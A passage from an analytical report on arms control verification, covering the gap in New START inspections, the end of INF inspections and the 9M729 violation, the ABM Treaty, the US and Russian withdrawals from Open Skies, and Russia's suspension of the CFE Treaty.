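Bond also worried that Russia could legally keep spare warheads and missiles near its bases and bring them together at short notice, because New START, unlike START, did not limit spare missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* replied that he overstated what START had done. START limited some spare mobile missiles, but for missiles based on submarines and in silos it limited only the launchers.

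DeSutter also doubted that inspections could enforce the new warhead limit. Suppose inspectors expected to find two warheads on a missile and found six. Under START, that could itself have been a violation if six exceeded the number assigned to that type of missile. New START let any missile carry any number, so the discovery would not prove that Russia had exceeded the total limit of 1,550. This is true, but if the hosts had just declared two warheads on that missile, finding six would show that the declaration was false, even if Russia offered an excuse.

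DeSutter also dismissed the identification codes on missiles and bombers as "verification by paint" because satellites could not read them. She thought the satellites were in poor shape too and could do less than they had under START. If she was right, relying on satellites alone would have been riskier in 2010, but she gave no details that an outsider could check.

START's inspections had not always worked as intended. DeSutter said that some Russian warhead covers had prevented American inspectors from confirming how many warheads were underneath, and Bond accused Russia of persistent obstruction. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, said the two sides had resolved the most significant disputes, including the one over warhead inspections. According to The Moscow Times (2010), the rest were minor technical matters that "went away when START went out of force".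 The access that ended in December 2009 was therefore valuable, but inspectors had not seen everything even before the gap.

### Did estimates of Russian forces go wrong?

At first glance, Russia's first declaration under New START seemed to show that losing access had quickly left analysts poorly informed. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011), published on 1 June, listed 1,537 deployed warheads declared by Russia as of 5 February. In August 2010, The Washington Post had put the number of deployed Russian warheads able to reach the United States at about 2,500. A reader commenting on *Some New START data released* (2011), a post on a weblog about Russian nuclear forces, noted that the most common outside estimate was 2,430, almost 900 more than Russia declared.

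| Figure for Russia | Warheads | Missiles and bombers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| START data, July 2009 | 3,897 | 809 | A fixed number of warheads for each type, including on launchers that were empty but not yet destroyed |
| Outside estimates | 2,430 | 534 | Analysts' estimates of deployed forces |
| New START declaration, February 2011 | 1,537 | 521 | Warheads loaded on missiles, plus one for each bomber |

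Most of the difference probably comes from the bombers, each of which New START counted as a single warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Russia's total included 76 bombers, which leaves 1,461 warheads on missiles. Analysts estimating the actual number of weapons will count many more than one per bomber.

Subtracting the 1,461 missile warheads from the outside estimate of 2,430 leaves 969 weapons for 76 bombers, or about 13 each. START allowed Russian bombers to carry up to 16 cruise missiles, so the counting rule could explain the entire gap, though it may not. If the analysts had allowed only ten weapons per bomber, their figure for missile warheads would have been 1,670, a noticeable but not extreme overestimate of 14%.

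The estimate for missiles and bombers was much closer. The Federation had counted 534 deployed, 2.5% more than the 521 Russia declared. The Federation suggested that some submarines had not been carrying a full set of missiles. Analysts can see launchers from above, so they had less need of inspectors to count them.

These were outsiders, and the government had better sources. At the July 2010 hearing, senators heard an official estimate that Russia's warheads and delivery systems were already "moving or have moved into the range of the treaty". The declaration was largely consistent with this. Russia was just under the limit of 1,550 warheads and well under the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *Breaking Down the First New START Data Exchange* (Reif, 2011) gives its total of launchers and bombers as 865, still somewhat above the limit of 800. The official estimate was so vague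 that it would have been hard to get wrong, but it does show that the government had a fair idea of the size of Russia's forces seven months after the inspections stopped.

These estimates were good partly because of START. Anyone estimating Russia's forces in 2010 could begin with a detailed declaration from July 2009, backed by years of inspections. A missile force does not change much in fourteen months, but the estimates would probably have got worse with each year without a new declaration.

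### Did the United States change its own forces?

Worst-case planning costs money only when a government acts on it. In July 2010, while the United States had no inspectors in Russia, James Miller described plans to shrink the American force. The Pentagon would keep up to 420 of its 450 land-based missiles, with one warhead on each, along with no more than 240 deployed submarine missiles and up to 60 nuclear bombers. Because these plans assumed that the Senate would approve New START, they do not prove that the military was comfortable without inspections, but they do show that seven months without them had not led it to plan for a larger force.

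When Senator Carl Levin questioned him, Chilton agreed that without verification he would assume a larger Russian force, and that extra American warheads would cost more. But he said someone would still have to decide what to spend in response to the uncertainty, and he did not suggest that anyone had. There was little reason to decide in 2010, because the presidents had signed a new treaty. A planner who expects inspectors back within a year or so has no need to order weapons that take much longer to build.

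Testimony at the same hearing gives reason to doubt that the cost would have been large even without a treaty. The State Department had concluded that Russian cheating under New START would have "little if any effect" on America's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, since its submarines at sea would survive. Chilton agreed, as far as deterrence was concerned. Senator John McCain asked what the point of a treaty was if cheating did not matter, and Chilton conceded that it did matter in other ways. McCain's question also applies to the loss of inspections. If extra Russian warheads would not endanger American retaliation, the United States would not need to match every warhead it feared Russia might have. It might still want to for political reasons, such as reassuring allies, but that is a weaker basis for predicting a costly build-up.

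Spending on nuclear weapons rose during the gap, but not because the United States was missing data about Russia. The administration asked for an extra $624 million for the weapons laboratories and factories in the 2011 budget, as part of a plan to spend about $80 billion over ten years. Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the weapons complex, testified that it needed the investment whether or not the Senate ratified the treaty. In November the administration offered another $4.1 billion over five years to meet Kyl's demands for more money.

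## Why did leaving the ABM and INF treaties end almost no access?

American inspections of Russian missile sites under the INF Treaty ended eighteen years before the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The treaty's ban on missiles had no end date, but Article XI allowed inspections for only 13 years after the treaty took effect in June 1988. They stopped at midnight on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*, while both governments were still in the treaty. The ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, had never allowed inspections.

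### Thirteen years of INF inspections

In July and August 1988, each side carried out baseline inspections to check the other's first declaration. The Soviet Union had 133 sites subject to inspection, some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the United States had 31. Inspectors then watched each side destroy its missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American by May 1991. When a base closed, inspectors had 60 days to make a close-out visit and confirm that the missiles and their equipment were gone. Short-notice inspections of declared and formerly declared sites continued for the full 13 years.

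The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna, up to 30 at each site, lived outside the factory gates and checked vehicles leaving. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that also travelled on a truck. The Moscow Times (2012) explains that the Americans had to be sure no SS-20 was leaving inside the slightly larger SS-25. At Magna, Soviet inspectors watched a plant that had made the banned Pershing II.

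The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives counts for the first six years. Its figures for continuous monitoring are probably counts of staff changes at the two factories.

| Kind of inspection | By the United States, to June 1994 | By the Soviet Union and its successors, to June 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 100 | 27 |
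| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | 290 | 279 |

Official totals differ for the inspections made over the whole 13 years. Ambassador Steven Steiner said in Moscow on 21 May 2001 that the United States had made 540 inspections and the other parties 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). Five days earlier, the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) had listed 851 for the United States and 540 for the other side. Steiner's two figures add up to 851, so the fact sheet probably listed the combined total as the American one and the American total as the other side's.

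The earlier counts support Steiner. American teams had made 459 inspections by June 1994, not counting continuous monitoring, and the treaty allowed them 80 more short-notice visits, which would bring the total to 539 if they used them all. Russia and the other successor states seem to have used only 36 of their 80. They may have found the late visits less useful or harder to afford.

There was also less for anyone to find by then, because inspectors were mostly revisiting places where missiles used to be.

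### What the exit in 2019 did end

Some data exchanges continued after the inspections ended, because the INF Treaty required updated data every six months for as long as it lasted. *START and INF treaty inspections* (2012) reports that a State Department spokesman said that year that the parties were still exchanging the required notifications. But most of the data and notifications concerned missiles that no longer existed. One exception was ten days' notice before the launch of certain research rockets, which the treaty allowed although they might otherwise have counted as banned missiles.

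Leaving the INF Treaty also ended its bans on interfering with national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and on hiding weapons from them. New START still banned interference, but its ban on concealment covered only the long-range weapons it limited, so Russia could now legally conceal intermediate-range missiles.

The Special Verification Commission also ended in 2019. Any party could call a meeting to raise a suspected violation or agree on new ways of checking, and the commission had met 26 times by 2001. Governments could ask questions there but had no right to see anything. The United States probably lost little information when it ended, since it had spent more than five years asking Russia about one missile, the 9M729, and had received mainly denials.

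### How the United States found the 9M729

The 9M729 is a ground-launched cruise missile, which flies like a small pilotless aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement from his office in late 2018, describes how Russia disguised its tests of the missile.

Russia used an exemption in Article VII that let a party test a cruise missile over a banned distance from a fixed launcher on land, provided that it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. An observer who saw only one kind of test could have thought it was legal.

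American analysts therefore had to show that both launchers had fired the same missile. According to The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018), this would presumably require advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry. Washington gave Moscow the coordinates of the tests, the Russian designation of the launcher vehicle and the names of the companies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). A satellite can locate a launch but is unlikely to supply company names. The names suggest intercepted messages or human sources, though the United States has not made its methods public.

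The United States was slow to detect the violation. Russia began testing the missile in the late 2000s, but the United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and declared a violation in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* offered two explanations for the delay: intelligence agencies had disagreed about the missile's range, or the early flights had stayed under 500 kilometres. By late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile.

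Secret intelligence was also hard to use to convince anyone else. Coats said Russia kept demanding more information to work out how the United States had detected the missile, and that it acknowledged the missile existed only after Washington published its Russian name. Each detail the Americans released to support their accusation could have helped Russia hide the next missile. Inspectors' findings don't have this problem, because the host already knows what they saw. In 2001, the United States probably lost more in evidence it could show openly than in ability to detect cheating.

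When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it lost none of the methods it had used to find the 9M729. Leaving may even have made later Russian tests easier to interpret, since Russia no longer needed to pass off a land-based missile as a naval one.

### Would permanent inspections have caught it?

If inspectors had kept coming after 2001, Russia might not have built the missile, or the United States might have found it sooner. Letting the inspections lapse would then have done the harm, and the withdrawal eighteen years later would hardly matter. Vaddi made a related argument to Congress in 2019. He thought Russia's compliance with New START, which had inspections, and its violation of the INF Treaty showed the value of active verification. The timing also fits, because Coats said secret development began "probably by the mid-2000s", within a few years of the last INF inspection.

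The parties could have amended the treaty to keep the inspections going, but the rules in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* suggest that extending them would have left large gaps. Short-notice inspections excluded missile factories. Continuous monitoring applied to plants that made, or had made, certain ballistic missiles, but the Novator design bureau developed the 9M729 as a cruise missile. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START until December 2009, while Russia was developing and beginning to test the 9M729, but that plant made ballistic missiles.

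Inspectors could visit only bases and support sites that the parties had declared under the treaty, so Russia could have kept the new missile away from them. They had perhaps the best chance of seeing it at a test range, because the treaty counted test ranges as support sites. Even there, they were only counting the missiles and launchers present, and Russia could have delayed a test until they left.

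Inspectors might not have recognised the 9M729 if they had seen it. In 2017 the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told The Moscow Times that it probably looked identical to the Kalibr, a cruise missile that Russia had fired from ships. He also thought it used the same type of launcher as the Iskander, a shorter-range system that the treaty allowed. The 9M729 was illegal because of its range, which the treaty defined for cruise missiles as the distance they could fly before running out of fuel. Inspectors could not have determined that by counting missiles at a base.

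Vaddi's comparison also leaves out Russia's motives. New START limited how many long-range missiles Russia could keep, while the INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapon that the Russian military wanted. According to *Russia, China, Arms Control, and the Value of New START* (Countryman, 2019), the Russian military was "never happy" about the ban. Russia might have complied with New START and cheated on the INF Treaty even if both had allowed inspections.

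Permanent inspections would still have made cheating harder, and might have delayed the programme, because Russia would have had to keep the missile away from every site open to inspectors. But to have a good chance of detecting the cheating, the United States would have needed access to cruise missile factories and current Iskander bases, and some way to check the missile's range. It had no right to any of these in 2001.

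### Proposals for new inspections

Countryman, a former senior State Department official, proposed that NATO promise not to field INF-range missiles in Europe as long as Russia kept its own where they could not reach NATO territory. Because the United States and Russia disagreed about how far the 9M729 could fly, they could bar such missiles from the area west of the Ural Mountains. Satellites, Open Skies flights and, if necessary, new on-site inspections would check the missiles' locations, which are easier to establish than their range.

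Russia had its own complaint, that launchers at the US Aegis Ashore missile defence sites in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The United States adapted these launchers from a naval model that does fire them, but says the land version cannot. In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) suggested looking for visible differences between the two versions that would settle the matter. If there were none, Russian inspectors could choose some of the launchers and look inside, with the host country's consent. They would learn what the launchers held that day, but Russia would still have to trust the United States not to load something else later.

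Both plans came from outside government and depended on promises that either side could withdraw. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Russia has since cancelled its own moratorium on these missiles, so inspectors would have no Russian promise of restraint to verify.

### The ABM Treaty had no inspections to lose

The ABM Treaty mostly limited things that satellites and radars could detect. As amended in 1974, it allowed each side one defended area with at most 100 launchers for interceptors, missiles that shoot down other missiles. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) also required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The United States objected to a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia,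 without needing inspectors. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* instructed American delegates to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle it.

When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it lost that treaty's protection for its satellites, but START I and the INF Treaty still protected them. It also lost the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could discuss suspected violations. The commission could not punish anyone, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

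Russia, which had not chosen to leave, faced the greater uncertainty. The United States withdrew to build defences that the treaty banned. Russian satellites could still photograph the launch sites, but Russian planners could no longer assume that the United States would stop at 100 launchers. No inspection or data exchange could have replaced that limit.

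## Who lost the imagery when the United States and Russia left Open Skies?

Unlike the ABM and INF treaties, Open Skies still gave its members regular access to one another's territory when the United States left in November 2020. Russia followed in December 2021.

American aircraft had flown over Russia almost three times as often as Russian aircraft had flown over the United States, which suggests that the United States gave up more than it gained. But its spy satellites took sharper pictures than the treaty allowed. Most of its allies had no such satellites, and their flights over Russia ended when Russia left too.

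### How members came to trust the pictures

The treaty allowed still and video cameras, infrared scanners with a resolution of 50 centimetres, and radar with a resolution of three metres, as Woolf told Congress in *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* (2019). All sensors had to use technology that any member could buy. By early 2020, however, members had certified only photographic cameras, as Brookes noted in *Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now* (2020), a Heritage Foundation paper.

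A camera records finer detail the lower it flies. If it can just distinguish objects 30 centimetres apart at a height of 2,000 metres, it can distinguish objects about 15 centimetres apart at 1,000 metres. Experts from the member states examined each new camera and set a minimum height to limit the detail it could record. A sharper camera had to fly higher, but it could then photograph a wider strip of ground. The Russian Foreign Ministry relied on this rule when it argued that its new digital cameras could not produce more detailed images than the old ones.

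At the treaty's resolution limit of 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck but not much more, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Washington Pulls out of Open Skies Treaty, Distressing Allies but Pleasing Moscow* (2020).

The host's officers could inspect the aircraft before take-off and join the flight. After the flight, the crew converted digital images to an agreed format that prevented further processing and permanently deleted the original files, as Larry MacFaul explained for the European Leadership Network (2019). These checks made it hard for a government to dismiss an embarrassing photograph as a fake.

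Members also had to agree unanimously each year on how many flights each could make over the others, so a single dispute could stop flights for everyone. This happened in 2018, when Russia and Georgia could not resolve a dispute over flights near their border. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a review for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that no regular flights took place that year. Woolf's account of the American debate in November 2019 mentions no resulting gap in what the United States knew about Russian forces. This is only weak evidence that the flights were dispensable, since she was summarising public arguments and intelligence agencies rarely disclose such gaps.

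### Who flew over whom

Members had made about 1,500 flights by October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Péczeli's *Five reasons why the US should not withdraw from the Open Skies* (2019) gives the totals for the United States and Russia from 2002 to 2016, and Brookes gives the later figures.

| Period | American flights over Russia | Russian flights over the United States |
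|---|---|---|
| 2002–2016 | 196 | 71 |
| 2019 | 18 | 8 |
| 2020 (flights allotted) | 21 | 7 |

Russia flew mostly over countries other than the United States. In *An Open Question*, Frank (2020) found that Russia and Belarus together made more than 87% of their flights over Europe and Canada.

America's allies also flew over Russia often, but sources disagree on how often. Péczeli counts more than 500 allied flights in addition to the American ones, whereas the American Security Project gives more than 500 as the total for all countries. The quotas support the lower count. Russia and Belarus had to accept at most 42 flights a year, or 714 from 2002 to 2019, excluding 2018. Together, 500 allied flights and the American flights in the table would have filled that quota even without any American flights in 2017. Even on the lower count, allies made about 300 flights over Russia up to 2016, about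 50% more than the United States.

Forty-two flights a year over Russia, the largest country in the world, is about one every nine days. *The Open Skies Treaty and Prospects for European Confidence-Building Measures*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, fairly called this monitoring "fleeting". The flights could show what was at a base on a given day, but not follow forces as they moved. The notice period also gave Russia enough time to pause a sensitive exercise.

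### What American officials thought the flights were worth

When the Senate considered the treaty in 1992, officials and outside experts broadly agreed that the United States would learn little from its own flights. According to Woolf, Ambassador John Hawes, the US representative at the Open Skies talks, expected the United States to benefit indirectly. He thought countries without satellites would learn much more about their neighbours and feel safer, which would make Europe more secure.

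In August 2019, President Trump posted a classified photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site, giving the public a rare look at the quality of American satellites. *Eurasia Daily Monitor* put the photograph's resolution at better than ten centimetres, at least three times as fine as the treaty allowed.

Intelligence officials who discussed the treaty in public worried mainly about what Russia could see. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in February 2015 that Open Skies "was designed for a different era", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia’s Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA “Concern”* (2015). The House Armed Services Committee's transcript *World Wide Threats* (2017) records that on 2 March 2016 he compared the old film cameras to Polaroids and the new digital ones to high-definition video. He said Russia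 could use digital images to gain "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and infrastructure. Defense News' *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US* (2016) reported that military and intelligence officials disagreed with the State Department, which defended the treaty.

Stewart also said this was intelligence he "would love to have personally", which suggests that the flights had some value even to a country with good satellites. But he did not estimate what American flights over Russia had contributed, and the congressman who questioned him had assumed that Russia gained more from the treaty because American satellites were better.

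Military commanders disagreed about how much Russia was gaining. The Federation of American Scientists compared two written answers to the same question from Congress in 2016. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, feared that Russia could secretly keep the raw digital files and enhance them beyond the treaty limit. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's submarine missile programme, wrote that the images were similar to those sold by satellite companies and were "of only incremental value" to Russia.

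The rule on deleting original files was meant to prevent what Rand described. If it worked, Russia got more pictures from the digital cameras but not sharper ones. Stewart was worried about the number of pictures as well as their quality, so the resolution limit addresses only part of his complaint.

Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote to Senator Deb Fischer in May 2018 that staying in the treaty was in the country's best interest (quoted in Reif, 2018, *GOP Takes Aim at Surveillance Treaty*). He valued the images because they were "verifiable and unclassified", so American diplomats could show them to other governments. He did not claim that they revealed things satellites had missed.

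Admiral Charles Richard took a similar view at his 2019 confirmation hearing to head US Strategic Command. He said Open Skies images could provide "indisputable evidence" without exposing American intelligence capabilities, but acknowledged a "counterintelligence cost". Officials who praised the treaty and those who criticised it may therefore have agreed more than they seemed to, since its supporters were talking about diplomacy and its critics about spying.

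### How much access was left by 2020

Russia had restricted some flights well before the United States left. From 2010 it barred flights within ten kilometres of its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states. In 2014 it limited each flight to 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia also rejected American requests to fly over central Moscow, although a Russian aircraft flew low over Washington in August 2017. In September 2019 it stopped an American and Canadian crew from flying over a major military exercise.

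The State Department nevertheless concluded that Russia's restrictions had not prevented the United States from gathering intelligence over the restricted areas, as Péczeli reported in December 2019. In Kaliningrad, aircraft could still reach any point, but Frank notes that a single flight could no longer cover the whole territory. Observers had to choose what to photograph or use more of their quota on several visits.

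In February 2020 Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian team fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, five more than the limit it had set. The American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe called the flight "very cooperative", but Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, said that Russia still treated its obligations more like guidelines, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia had also promised not to block future flights over exercises, according to Good Authority's *The U.S. plans to withdraw from the Open Skies treaty* (2020). Access to Russia was therefore improving slightly shortly before the United States gave it up by leaving the treaty.

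The United States was also not using all the access it had. Its two Open Skies aircraft dated from 1961, broke down often and still used film. They could not fly far enough to reach some of the Russian airfields open to them. According to Mattis, the United States completed only 64% of its planned flights over Russia in 2017. New aircraft would have fixed this, but in 2018 the House of Representatives voted to remove the $222 million the Pentagon had requested for them.

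### What the pictures did for allies

Former Secretary of State George Shultz said that for European states without satellites, Open Skies was "their only means of alleviating security concerns through timely overhead imagery". These states could join another member's flight or buy copies of its pictures, so they did not need their own aircraft. The United States could show its allies some of its satellite images, but clearing them for release was slow, and releasing them might reveal what the satellites could do.

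The treaty had its most important test in 2014, when Russia took Crimea and fighting spread in eastern Ukraine. Between March and July, members including Sweden, Ukraine and the United States made 22 flights. Lavikainen (2020), in *Turbulence in arms control*, a comment for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, writes that all of them were over Russia. Brookes and RUSI say they were over both southwestern Russia and Ukraine, which is more plausible because flights over Ukraine could also monitor Russian troops across the border. Mattis later wrote that treaty images were "a key visual aid" when American officials discussed the crisis with allies and Russia.

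Russian officials also cited the flights as proof that they had nothing to hide and presented images from one flight to support their account, according to Frank. The US Department of Defense later complained that Russia used the treaty for propaganda. Agreed images narrowed the dispute over Ukraine without settling it. The checks on cameras and files could establish that a photograph of an empty field was genuine, but not that there were no troops in the next field.

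In June 2015, Under Secretary of State Rose Gottemoeller said that treaty members had been unable to fly near either side of the Russia-Ukraine border since a civilian airliner was shot down there the previous year (*Broken Treaties, Closing Skies*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2015). The State Department's later finding about Russian restrictions therefore does not mean that flights had always been possible where they mattered most.

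Crimea was closed to most members for a different reason. Russia designated a refuelling airfield there after annexing it, and Western governments stayed away because flying there with Russian officers on board could have implied that they recognised the annexation.

The United States made another well-known flight on 6 December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. At Ukraine's request, an American aircraft flew over the country with observers from the United States, Canada, Germany, France, Romania, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Members could arrange "extraordinary" flights like this one outside the quotas, so the lack of regular flights that year did not prevent it. The Pentagon said the timing was meant to reaffirm American support for Ukraine.

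Ukraine could have invited an American aircraft and allied observers into its own airspace without the treaty, so MacFaul's argument that this display of support could not have happened otherwise seems too strong. The treaty added a recognised procedure and pictures that every member could obtain. It also allowed Ukraine to offer allied observers a certified flight over Russia, which it could not have done without the treaty.

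### What the United States lost and kept

The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 and left on 22 November. The Congressional Research Service confirmed in April 2021 that the United States no longer took part in flights or received the data other members collected. Péczeli had expected allies to keep passing information about Russia to Washington, which would have reduced the loss, but Russia was determined to stop them.

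Brookes thought some information could be hard to replace, because treaty flights could sometimes answer questions that were not important enough to get satellite time. *The U.S. Withdrawal from Open Skies* (Bouffard and Lackenbauer, 2020) argued that leaving would make Russian forces in the Arctic harder to see. Neither paper estimates how much the satellites would miss. The ageing American aircraft could not have provided much regular coverage of an area as large as the Arctic.

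Leaving the treaty saved the United States money. The Air Force retired its two aircraft in May and June 2021 and no longer needed replacements, which would have cost about $250 million including digital cameras. Senator Fischer had warned in 2018 that a lack of working aircraft meant "we're hurting ourselves", but the aircraft were based in her home state of Nebraska. If satellites could cover most of what the flights had covered, the savings may have exceeded the cost of replacing the lost information.

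After the United States left the treaty, Russia could still use its two new Tu-214ON observation aircraft to photograph American bases in any European country that belonged to it. In May 2020, sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers had warned that Russia would be able to monitor American forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia.

The United States also lost its veto over new sensors. In 2018 it had used the veto to delay Russia's digital cameras for about two weeks before dropping its objection. Brookes reported concerns that, without the United States, the remaining members might let Russia use infrared and radar sensors over their territory, including American bases there. Each European host could still put its own officers on board, but the United States would have to rely on allies to protect its interests.

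The Trump administration argued that leaving was worthwhile because it would stop Russia from photographing American infrastructure. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia appeared to be using the images to plan attacks with precision weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty allowed this photography, and the administration gave no examples of Russia using the pictures for targeting. Still, leaving did end the flights over American territory, which was a benefit if Stewart was right about their value.

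Critics of the treaty argued that commercial satellites could replace the flights for the United States and its allies, and that Russia learned too much from flying over America. These arguments were hard to combine, because satellites could probably also replace much of what Russia learned. Supporters had a similar problem when they said that the flights gave allies something satellites could not, but gave Russia almost nothing. Each side could resolve the contradiction only by arguing that the users had different needs. For example, an ally might need a picture it could publish, whereas a Russian targeting officer would not care whether others could verify it.

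### What changed when Russia left

At first, the other members expected to continue the treaty. Twelve European countries said in May 2020 that they would keep implementing it, and members agreed on flight quotas for the following year. Their aircraft could still fly over Russia. Russia could still make most of its usual flights, since the American exit had ended less than 13% of the flying that Russia and Belarus had been doing.

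Russia objected that images of its territory might still reach Washington. Within days of the American notice, Moscow called for a way to exclude the United States from image sharing. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov raised the issue again with the other members that October. A ban would have been hard to enforce, because NATO governments routinely share intelligence and Russia could not monitor what they did with the images they bought. Davis lists unauthorised sharing among the problems that members had to solve to keep the treaty going.

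Before the American exit, Péczeli predicted that Russia would probably stop accepting flights if it could no longer fly over the United States. On 15 January 2021, less than two months after the United States left, Russia announced that it would begin withdrawing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Will Not Rejoin Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reported that the Biden administration told Moscow on 27 May that it would not rejoin, citing Russia's failure to return to compliance. Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia left that December.

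Russia gave up far more of its own flights by leaving than it had lost when the United States left. It also stopped European aircraft from photographing its territory. Russia had satellites, so it could probably manage without the flights better than most of its neighbours could. Leonid Ivashov, a retired Russian general, said in 2020 that the treaty played no significant role in Russia's security.

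| | When the United States left | When Russia left |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lost flights over Russia and copies of other members' images | Lost nothing further under the treaty |
| Russia | Lost flights over the United States; kept those over Europe and Canada | Lost flights over Europe and Canada |
| Other members | Lost flights over the United States and the use of American aircraft; kept flights over Russia | Lost flights over Russia |

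The remaining members can still fly over one another, but these flights are less useful because European members had flown mainly over Russia and Belarus, and most of the remaining countries were already on good terms. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *How a US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* predicted that the treaty would remain useful in the Balkans, where it let the countries of the former Yugoslavia monitor one another's forces. It also suggested persuading Belarus to stay in the treaty separately from Russia, which would have preserved flights next to Russia but not over it.

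Some allies had spent money on flights they could no longer make. Germany had rolled out a converted Airbus for long-range Open Skies missions in June 2019, two and a half years before Russia left. Finland, then outside NATO, had flown over Russia every year. Before Russia left, Lavikainen warned that NATO members would rely more on American intelligence and that countries outside the alliance would permanently lose a significant source of information.

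### Could allies buy the pictures instead?

By 2020, commercial satellites could already match the treaty's cameras for detail. Images from one of them, WorldView-3, had a resolution of 31 centimetres, barely coarser than the treaty limit. The House's 2018 defence bill required a plan and cost estimate for replacing the treaty by sharing commercial images with every member except Russia.

Supporters of the treaty replied that satellites cannot see through cloud. An aircraft can sometimes fly underneath, but each treaty camera had a minimum operating height, so low cloud could still block the view. Radar works through cloud, and the treaty allowed it, but members had not certified any radar by 2020.

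They also claimed that aircraft were faster than satellites. Péczeli compared the treaty's 72 hours' notice with the days it can take to move a satellite into place. But the crew had to wait at least another 24 hours after submitting a flight plan, so the first picture came about four days after the request. The European Council on Foreign Relations judged that satellites gave Russia and the United States better information more quickly.

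Cost was a more serious problem for poorer members. Old satellite pictures can be cheap, but Brookes argued that regularly paying a company to photograph particular places might be too expensive for them. The European Council on Foreign Relations disagreed, describing commercial images as cheap by the late 2010s, but observed that small states still liked the flights. They may have wanted a say in where the camera pointed, or valued the chance to meet Russian officers.

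Agreement about where a picture came from was the hardest thing to replace. Woolf reported concerns that members might not trust commercial images because someone could have altered them. Russia could not easily dispute the origin of a treaty photograph because it had helped certify the cameras and had officers on the aircraft, but it had no such role in commercial photography. Even if several satellite companies photographed the same place, making a forgery unlikely, Russia could still reject all of their pictures. This matters more in a negotiation with Moscow than in a military headquarters, where analysts only need to convince their own commanders.

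European governments could also have built satellites together, as *Eurasia Daily Monitor* suggested. They would have controlled the cameras, but the satellites would have cost much more than sharing a few aircraft. Buying pictures from an American company or asking Washington for intelligence would have cost less, but either would have left them relying on the country whose exit had helped end their flights over Russia.

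## How did Russia keep receiving NATO's data after suspending the CFE Treaty?

Russia stopped reporting its forces under the CFE Treaty on 12 December 2007. That same week, NATO's treaty members sent their own annual figures to the other parties, including Russia, and they did so again for the next three Decembers. Russia had only suspended the treaty, and the other members took four years to stop sending it data. By contrast, a state that withdrew from Open Skies lost access to the overflight images on the day it left.

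### What the treaty showed

Every December the treaty's 30 parties exchanged figures for the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters they would have between the Atlantic and the Urals on 1 January, broken down by unit and location. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) lists the other updates Russia had to send during the year. Each July it had to give new figures for the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, where lower limits applied. It also had to report permanent changes in how its forces were organised, and any change of 10% or more in the weapons assigned to a unit. With these updates, another government could follow a single unit's tanks through the year.

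Russia had also hosted about 50 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*. A party could refuse an inspection of a site it had declared only if too many teams would be in the country at once.

The December figures helped determine how many inspections each state had to accept the following year. Because Russia did not provide its own, NATO also lacked the numbers it needed to plan inspections there. NATO's verification committee used the previous year's data instead, according to the U.S. State Department's *RFG and Readout of VCC and VCC Experts Meeting* (2007), a leaked cable written a week after the suspension.

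### Four years of one-way reporting

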